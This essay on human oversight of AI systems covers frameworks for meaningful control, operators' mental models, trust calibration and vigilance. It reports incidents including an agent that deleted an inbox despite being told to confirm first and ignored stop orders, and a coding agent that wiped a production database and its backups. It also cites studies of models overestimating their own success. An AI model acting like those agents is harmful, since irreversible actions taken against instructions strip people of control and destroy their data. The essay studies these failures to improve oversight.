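# Human operators and the control of AI systems: knowledge, attention, understanding and motivation

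## What the operator has to contribute

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it works and step in when it goes wrong. Armies, hospitals and software companies rely on it to catch errors that testing missed, and some laws require it. The person who does this job is the operator, who in the case of a personal AI assistant is usually the user. Whether operators can prevent harm depends on what they know, notice and care about, as well as on the controls they have.

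In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, gave OpenClaw access to her email. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human input, in this case by running commands on her computer. Yue had told it to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her inbox without confirming anything and kept going while she sent orders to stop from her phone. She then ran to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

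Few operators will be better qualified than Yue, who works on AI safety, was watching the agent, and badly wanted it to stop. But she had no stop command that worked from where she was, and she did not know how a much larger inbox could affect the agent. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, she had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it did well enough that she trusted it. She later suspected that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its record of the conversation to save space and can lose an instruction.

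*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law requires it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned these people, trained them and given them a place in the organisation. Several people often share the work. An operator may check single outputs while a specialist looks at borderline cases and developers follow the system's behaviour over months. Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Interventions range from correcting one output to retraining the system.

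Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is a handover, where a person takes over when the system fails. Catching the system's errors is harder. The hardest way is to overrule wrong outputs and leave right ones alone so reliably that person and machine together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

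### Three layers and three phases

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum place the operator within a three-layer framework for keeping a system under control. The technical layer contains the conditions that the machine must meet, and the governance layer contains the political and institutional conditions. The socio-technical layer sits between them and contains what they describe as the psychological and motivational conditions that operators must meet. They cross these layers with three phases of use, which gives nine cells.

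| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | Institutions lay down who must answer to whom | No mechanism found in the literature | A forum can demand an account and impose sanctions |
| **Socio-technical** | The operator sets control measures and appreciates the system's capabilities and limitations | The operator interacts meaningfully with the system and understands what it is doing | The operator inspects the system's behaviour and accounts for it |
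| **Technical** | The system receives the right input from the operator | A feedback mechanism compares output with goals | People can verify the output and the process behind it |

The middle row concerns the operator. Control measures are the limits within which the system may act. In the Dutch armed forces, from which the three authors took their examples, these include the rules of engagement and the boundaries of the area of operations. During a mission, a forward air controller can control the release of a weapon more or less tightly. After each use of a weapon, the unit files a report, which goes through the military police to the public prosecutor. For a mail agent, the equivalents are a setting that forbids permanent deletion, a person who can follow what the agent is doing to the inbox, and a log from which that person can later work out what happened.

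The cells depend on one another. An operator who set no limits beforehand has little to enforce later, and one without a log cannot account for what happened. If nobody ever asks for an account, the operator also has less motive to inspect the system. This is part of what has been called the socio-technical accountability gap.

The framework was written for autonomous weapons, and when it is applied to them, the operator's cell for the period of use is empty. A human still sets the goal, but a fully autonomous weapon chooses its own means, so no operator controls its individual actions once it is on its way. Even for less autonomous weapons, the paper leaves open whether an operator could supervise effectively at such speed. It suggests this might depend on whether the preparation and the later review give the operator enough capacity and motivation.

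Nothing in the operator's row is specific to weapons, though. The paper that set out the framework suggests trying it next on self-driving cars, firefighting and disaster-relief drones. Gaube and colleagues make a similar division for AI in general, into human, technical and organisational factors. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI tool to flag suspected bleeding in head scans. Radiologists review the flags, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the tool's performance. The related idea of meaningful human control has been applied even more widely. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists applications to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation, and works through the case of AI-based hiring.

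### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control began as a slogan in the debate about autonomous weapons, where it meant that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but engineers could do little with the idea because nobody had spelled out what control meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) tried to supply a theory. It builds on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees a good reason to go out and help someone, but cannot, lacks a mechanism that responds to reasons. A brainwashed person acts from a mechanism that belongs to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven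 let the mechanism include machines, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Under the **tracking** condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts around it. The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system tracks the proposition that there are children at a target if two conditionals hold: if there were no children, it would not report any, and if there were children, it would report them. Because these conditionals also cover cases that haven't occurred, they rule out systems that have only been lucky so far. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it turned out to be detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

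The system has to track human reasons in the same way, so that its behaviour would change if the person's reasons did. Yue's agent did what she wanted on the toy inbox, but that was about as little evidence of tracking as the classifier's perfect score. The agent carried on when she changed her mind on her real inbox.

A system that tracks human reasons is not necessarily good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is clearly to blame. The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. It can mean what a person wants at the time or what really counts for and against an action, and these differ whenever the person is mistaken.

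The **tracing** condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who has, or is in a position to have, both technical and moral understanding. Technical understanding means knowing what the system can do and what effects its use may have. Moral understanding means knowing that others may rightly hold this person to account for those effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who is in no state to control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

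Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example to show why a single person must have both kinds of understanding. The programmers of a weapon know its limits very well but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but they lack training and overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody is malicious, and all the necessary understanding exists somewhere in the organisation, but nobody who could foresee the trouble feels responsible for preventing it. In practice, then, tracing requires either that technical knowledge reach the person who feels answerable or that the person with the knowledge be made to feel answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the purpose is prevention, not only finding someone to blame afterwards.

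### Operator, commander or designer

The condition doesn't specify who this person is, and writers on autonomous weapons disagree about it. Peter Asaro, a critic of these weapons, holds that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda replies that no operator need be involved at that stage, so long as the commander who deploys the weapon has followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. Following the procedure correctly confines the weapon to circumstances in which it will behave as the commander intends. A commander who deploys it in any other circumstances is culpable for that decision, so the outcome can be traced to a person in either case.

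Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control in the moral sense does not require closeness in space or time, and that the reasons a system tracks may be those of designers, programmers or legislators. They disagree with him about the facts. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, listed what a general would have to weigh before each deployment, including whether the weapon can comply with humanitarian law in that particular battlespace, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its monitors are trained. An official procedure can require commanders to weigh all this without making them able to do so, and it does not make them feel that the machine's actions are theirs.

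The dispute now applies to a real attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, two years earlier. AI identified the targets. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." By Asaro's standard, nobody controlled that attack. By Roorda's, whether anyone did depends on how much the person who selected the area knew about the drones and about who might be there.

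The two sides seem to have somewhat different worries. One is who will answer for an outcome, which a commander or designer can do if they meet the tracing condition. The other is how to stop an error that nobody foresaw, which only someone present at the time can do. The developers of OpenClaw may have understood compaction well, but they were not in Yue's house to intervene. Where a system moves too fast for any operator, the burden falls on whoever set its limits, and blaming the person at the screen would be unfair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make it a design rule that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

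### Four conditions of effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable checklist for operators. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four things a person needs to do this reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Yue's case shows that each contributes something the others do not.

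**Causal power** is the power to bring about a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the agent or its effects. Yue lacked it, because the stop messages she sent from her phone were what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. An operator can also lack causal power because the agent acts too fast for even a perfect stop button to help much. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software company PocketOS's entire production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

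Even with a stop command that works, Yue may lack **epistemic access**, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. If her phone is in her bag, or the agent reports only that it is tidying up, she won't know that she should use the command. According to Sterz and colleagues, the operator has to know that a risk is present and which action would avert it, but her knowledge need not be perfect. This sometimes requires knowledge of social norms as well as of the machine.

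Suppose she does see the messages, but after two nights without sleep she stares at them and does nothing. She then lacks **self-control**, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. Alcohol, a seizure or, less obviously, boredom would have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive. The job is then at least as much at fault as the person.

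Last, she may have the power and knowledge to step in, and be thinking clearly, but not mind losing the inbox. She then lacks **fitting intentions**, the desire to reduce the risk while giving due weight to the interests of others, and the emails are still lost. The paper's example is a racist who oversees a university's admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

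Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On a common philosophical view, people are morally responsible for something if they can affect it, know enough about it and are in command of their own actions. These are the first three conditions for effectiveness, and the fourth is fitting intentions. The racist in the admissions office is therefore fully responsible but ineffective, because he lacks the right intentions. An operator who has the best intentions but a stop button that doesn't work is not responsible for what happens next. If Yue bore any responsibility, it was for the earlier decision to move from the toy inbox to the real one, which is also where tracing would place it.

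The drawback of such general conditions is that they don't specify how much causal power is "sufficient" or which intentions are "fitting". The paper keeps these words vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things, and it treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, with no threshold. Gaube and colleagues use a different test, which is whether harm went down. An operator may meet all four conditions and still prevent nothing because the system never errs, and harm may fall for reasons unrelated to the operator. The four conditions are more useful for finding what to fix in an oversight job, while the record of harm is better for checking whether the fix worked.

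### In the loop and on the loop

Operators also differ in whether the system can proceed without them. People loosely describe this as being "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the phrases causally. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce any decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. On an older scale of automation, whose levels rise as the machine gains authority, this difference appears as just one more step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes in time.

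Yue's instruction to "confirm before acting" would have put her in the loop, with the agent needing her approval for every deletion. When the agent dropped that instruction, she was left on the loop without warning, supervising the agent with no working way to stop it.

Baum and Laux argue that a gate guarantees very little, though it might look like the safer arrangement because nothing happens without a human. Someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but isn't overseeing the system. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for targets from an AI system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer"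 for a person on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially.

This may draw the line too sharply. Keating also recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he correctly believed that the warning system was wrong. If the alarm could go no further without his report, Petrov was a gate, and few people would deny that he was overseeing the machine. Baum and Laux can account for him, because they allow one person to hold both roles. But his case suggests that a person's position in the chain matters less than whether they are prepared and free to say no.

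An operator can be on the loop in several ways, which differ in when the correction takes effect. An operator who watches in real time can still stop the current decision, while one who reads the logs every week can only influence later ones. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form, in which a person sets the bounds of permissible action in advance and revises them with experience. For example, a driver cannot intervene in automatic emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust how sensitive it is. Roorda's commander fits this anticipatory form, as long as the commander goes back to check how the weapon behaved.

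Reviewing logs is likely to become a common job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months while they oversaw an AI learning assistant with 159 student users. Each tutor was to review at least five conversations a week and give feedback on the assistant's answers. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before letting it change what students saw, and used it to update the model only once. The tutors had the expertise and time to judge the answers, but they had almost no causal power for most of the term and could not tell whether their interventions mattered.

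Holding both roles at once can create a conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who uses an AI system to pick the best applicants and must also guard against its unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent person who reviews patterns across many decisions, or having the software flag where the operator's judgment departs from an outside benchmark. They concede that neither removes the tension. Even an operator with only one role can slowly lose independence. Their example is an intensive care clinician who works for a long time with an AI early-warning system and comes to assess danger in patients much as its models do, even when overriding it.

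## Knowing what the system can and cannot do

Operators cannot check everything a system does, so they need some idea of where it is likely to go wrong. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, a framework for military AI, treats knowledge of the system as the first basis of control.

Psychologists call a person's picture of a machine a **mental model**. It can cover how the machine works, when it fails, or both. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, focus on when it fails, and call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its **error boundary**. In one example, a medical tool makes mistakes for older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who has learned this can overrule the tool at the right moments without knowing how it computes its answers. Kandul (2023) also notes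 that people can sometimes predict a system's performance from its past accuracy alone.

Operators judge what a system can and cannot do from their training, from watching it succeed and fail, from how confident it sounds, and from comparing it with people. All of these can mislead them about current AI. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that mental models taken from older, deterministic machines or from human teamwork do not fit systems that are superhuman at some tasks and brittle at others. Researchers often call such uneven abilities "jagged".

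### Calibrated trust

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See called trust **calibrated** when it matches what the automation can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't, and people who trust it too little fail to use it when it would help. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific, attaching to particular functions and situations instead of the machine as a whole.

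Suppose an AI tool processes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 950 of them right. The operator knows this and expects 95% accuracy on every kind of claim. But 100 of the claims are handwritten, and the tool gets only 70 of those right, compared with 880 of the other 900. The operator expects five errors among the handwritten claims, and there are 30. Her trust is calibrated for the claims as a whole, but it is 25 percentage points too high for the handwritten ones, which contain most of the errors.

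How much this matters depends on what errors cost. Suppose accepting a correct decision saves the company $4, accepting a wrong one costs it $16, and processing a claim by hand brings no gain or loss. If the tool's accuracy is *p*, accepting its decision is worth 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. Accepting the tool's decisions on handwritten claims would gain the company an average of $3 per claim at 95% accuracy, but loses it $2 at the true accuracy of 70%. The operator can avoid this loss without knowing the exact accuracy, since any estimate below 80% would lead her to process these claims by hand. An estimate of 85% is closer to the truth than 95%, but it would cost the company just as much because she would still accept the tool's decisions.

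### Learning from successes and failures

Bansal and colleagues used the same payoffs, in cents, to test whether people can learn an error boundary from experience. In their game, online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They could accept the advice or press a button that computed the right answer but earned them nothing. The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so the only way to earn money was to learn when Marvin was wrong. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers left the worst-scoring quarter out of the analysis.

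Players improved with practice. One player's Marvin failed on small circles. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her wrong decisions before round 45. Scores were lower when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, and they generally fell as the objects had more features.

Random errors could almost completely stop players from learning. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the others, players still improved over time. When it erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and also on 15% of the rest, their choices stayed close to 50% correct. Current language models are probably more like the second case, since they occasionally fail on the kinds of question they usually get right. The players also had an advantage over many operators, since they found out after every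 round whether they had chosen well.

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a real system. Forty-five people saw English machine translations of French speech, and for each sentence they could accept the translation or give up points for a professional one. They earned points if a question-answering program could then answer a question about the passage. In 11 of the 16 passages, a translation error would make the program fail unless it was replaced with the professional translation.

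Participants with fluent or intermediate French got better at identifying the bad sentences. The 13 with only basic French did not, and tended to buy more translations to be safe. People responded most to visible problems, such as an incomplete sentence. They had the most difficulty with errors that depended on the topic, although the system did worse on sport than on science. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, because an operator who can't tell when an output is wrong has little to learn from.

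Operators' knowledge of a system also goes out of date. Bansal and colleagues found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the person and the AI perform worse together, if the new model errs on inputs where people had learned to trust the old one. They recommend that developers penalise such new errors when training an update. This is a serious problem for anyone supervising a commercial language model, because the vendor may replace it within months. Some systems also change while in use. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) concludes that operators of weapons that keep learning will need extra training to keep their mental models and trust in line with the system.

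Experience can also make people trust a system too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people became averse to a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human.

### Expecting machines to fail like people

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a hypothetical example to show how a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model soon see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so it makes no errors. Users of the stronger model see it solve a multivariable problem and assume it can do single-variable calculus too, as a person almost certainly could. They give it all their mathematics,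 including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers focused on pairs likely to change it. They trained a small language model to predict these revisions. It predicted that people would revise 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

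With these predictions, the researchers measured how well people's expectations would fit the actual answers of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the person's estimate of the probability that it will. Each answer then scores

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The weight α is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss out on a right one. A person who weighs the two errors this way should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). In the insurance example α is 4, which gives the threshold of 80%.

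With the threshold at 50%, GPT-4 scored best of the eight models, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 99% it scored worst, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. That difference is small, though, and all eight models are now old. It is more worrying that every model scored low. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so 0.38 means that people would have given the model roughly a 62% chance of success on questions it failed. One of the models, Llama-2, correctly followed which football players had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed another that was worded almost identically. People who saw its correct answer had become more confident that it would solve the other puzzle.

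People have judged machines by human standards since the field of AI began. According to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), early researchers assumed that tasks easy for people would be easy for machines, until Marvin Minsky explained that "easy things are hard".

People also keep this habit when the evidence is against it. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) used maths tasks on which ChatGPT's success was uncorrelated with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its answers, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many results. They were less inclined to overuse the system when the experimenters made it seem less human. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. An operator with this habit will check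 most carefully the cases she would find difficult herself, and may miss errors in the ones that look easy.

### Sounding sure

People also judge what a speaker knows by how sure the speaker sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well this works with GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its own answer (its internal confidence), which participants could not see.

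They measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, and very little of it reached the reader. People also overestimated the models' overall accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

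Operators cannot fully rely on a model's own account of how sure it is. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated it. Models are also biased towards their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. The four figures should add up to 100%, but they came to between about 198% and 315% when the model had supposedly given the answer itself, and to between 135% and 243% when the user had supposedly given it.

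### What operators hear beforehand

Many people have an opinion of a system before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience corrects that opinion. They gave each of 162 people one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 to GPT-5 and Claude 4, and showed them a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Participants then used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

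Before starting the tasks, people who had read about a stronger model rated theirs 5.46 out of 7 for intelligence, while people who had read about a weaker one rated theirs 4.79. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not closed. People's opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they had become in working with it. How well the tasks had gone did not predict the size of the change.

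The description also affected what people did. In the acronym task, those who overrated their model submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as the text from those who underrated it. Their work was no worse, but these were creative tasks with no hidden errors to find. Keeping so close to the model's output would be dangerous in an operator who has to catch the model's errors.

The Patriot air-defence system shows that official training can be dangerous when it encourages operators to trust a system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames the demand for a fast veto, which leaves operators no time to doubt the system. The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about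 a minute to decide, after the system had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar.

But the board also criticised the crew's training before the war. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board similarly found that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software, an approach that suited heavy missile attacks.

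By the task force's count, Patriots in the Iraq war engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Suppose the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would still make about four false alarms, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been about friendly aircraft. A crew that knew the software's exact error rate could still trust an alarm far too much, unless somebody had also told them how few enemy missiles to expect. These crews lacked technical understanding, one of the two kinds that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for tracing, and the army that trained them was in a better position than they were to notice the gap.

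### Showing failures, weak spots and uncertainty

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a remedy in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process using an automated aid for diagnosing faults. They gave some participants only a warning that the aid could be wrong, and let the others experience wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later ones more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, though still not as thoroughly as they should have.

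Which failures trainees see probably matters too. The player who learned to distrust small red circles drew too narrow a lesson from real errors, and trainees who see two or three spectacular failures may do the same. Training should therefore include ordinary-looking cases where the system fails and hard-looking cases where it succeeds. It should also include false alarms, as the Patriot crews' training shows.

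Operators can also get a written account of the system's known weaknesses. In the insurance example, one line stating the tool's accuracy on handwritten claims would change the operator's decision. Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that summarises the errors observed, so that operators need not remember them all. But a list of past errors is little help with new tasks, so *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes measuring a system's underlying abilities, such as memory, perception and reasoning, and comparing them with what each task demands. This could warn an operator about a kind of task that nobody has tested. Neither a list nor a profile will help much with errors scattered at random, for which the operator needs a signal about the individual output.

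Steyvers and colleagues tried to convey language models' confidence in words. They had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and then analysed people's ratings of the explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. People judged how likely the model was to be right much more accurately than with ordinary explanations, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one, so the warning would have been more useful to an expert, or to someone who could pass the question on to one.

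Han and colleagues compared two other kinds of help for people judging translations. Highlighting probable errors raised accuracy, but participants came to depend on the highlights and learned less about the system. A transcript of what the system had heard was better for learning because it gave clues to where errors came from. The highlights were better than an operator could usually expect, since the program that produced them had a correct transcript.

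Displaying a model's confidence can only partly help operators tell its right answers from its wrong ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the confidence of language models typically separates right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would lose more than half of its correct answers. An operator who checked the doubtful answers instead would spend much of her time confirming correct ones.

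General knowledge about AI seems to help much less than knowledge of the particular job. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people who often used chatbots or felt comfortable with them were just as susceptible to a misleading description as everyone else. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study with 48 participants, people who had been taught how an AI writing assistant worked understood it better but left more errors in their letters. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers raised people's confidence in predicting the model from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. By contrast, a good command of French did help people learn where a translation system fails. An employer with one day to train an operator should probably spend it on the system's successes and failures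 in the operator's field, and set aside another day when the model changes.

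## Paying attention to a system that is usually right

An operator who knows where a system tends to fail must also be paying attention when it does. A good system may run for hours or weeks between serious errors, and an operator can easily miss the next one. Some operators keep watching but fail to notice the error. Others watch less closely because the system hardly seems to need it and they have other things to do. The difference matters because a rest break may help operators who are tired from watching, but it won't help those who have stopped.

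### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more signals as their watch went on. In one experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. Anyone paying attention could see the double jumps, but in a two-hour session people missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

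Psychologists call this decline the **vigilance decrement**. It occurs in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, CCTV monitoring and baggage screening, according to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*.

Researchers still disagree about why watchers' performance falls over time. Resource-depletion theories hold that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can replenish it. These theories are supported by the finding that performance falls faster when the task is more demanding, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* adds that lack of sleep seems to make the fall worse. Underload theories hold that watching is so monotonous that people respond automatically and their thoughts drift. Early versions attributed the decline to low arousal, but *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological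 models of attention system performance* points out that this could not explain why people find such dull tasks tiring and stressful.

A newer theory combines the two ideas. In this theory, the supply of attention stays the same, but people gradually lose control over where it goes, so more of it goes to daydreaming. In line with this, *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that people's control over their attention declined together with their vigilance.

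The theories differ on whether a second task would help a bored operator. If watching depletes attention, a second task will make her worse at watching, but if monotony is the problem, the extra task may keep her alert. Under both theories, she needs breaks.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a watch. This is the **low-prevalence effect**. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect matters in breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that these searches differ from Mackworth's test because the image stays in view until the searcher moves on. An operator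 who reviews an AI system's reports or code similarly has time to look again, but may not see any reason to.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to this effect, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

An operator who misses errors may be unable to recognise them, or may find them suspicious but want more evidence before objecting. **Signal detection theory** separates these possibilities. Suppose we represent how wrong each output looks to the operator as a number. The numbers for correct outputs form a bell curve. The numbers for errors form a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right, which overlaps the first. The operator objects to any output whose number is above a cut-off called the **criterion**.

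Her **sensitivity**, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. At *d′* = 0 she cannot tell errors from correct outputs at all. Researchers estimate it from the share of errors she catches (*H*) and the share of correct outputs she wrongly rejects (*F*):

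*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. If she lowers her criterion, she catches more errors and also rejects more correct outputs, but her sensitivity stays the same.

The best criterion depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. She should object when her impression is at least β times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong,

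β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss).

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a fuller version that includes the benefits of right decisions as well as the losses from wrong ones. The table shows what an operator with a sensitivity of 2 achieves if she follows the rule perfectly.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
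|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 | 1.98 | 74% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 19.98 | 31% | 0.6% |

If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, an operator who tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs equally, catches only about 10 errors. She lets 90 through and rejects about five correct outputs, making 95 mistakes, compared with 100 if she had approved everything without looking. She is almost useless as a safeguard, although she is doing her job as well as she can by her own standard.

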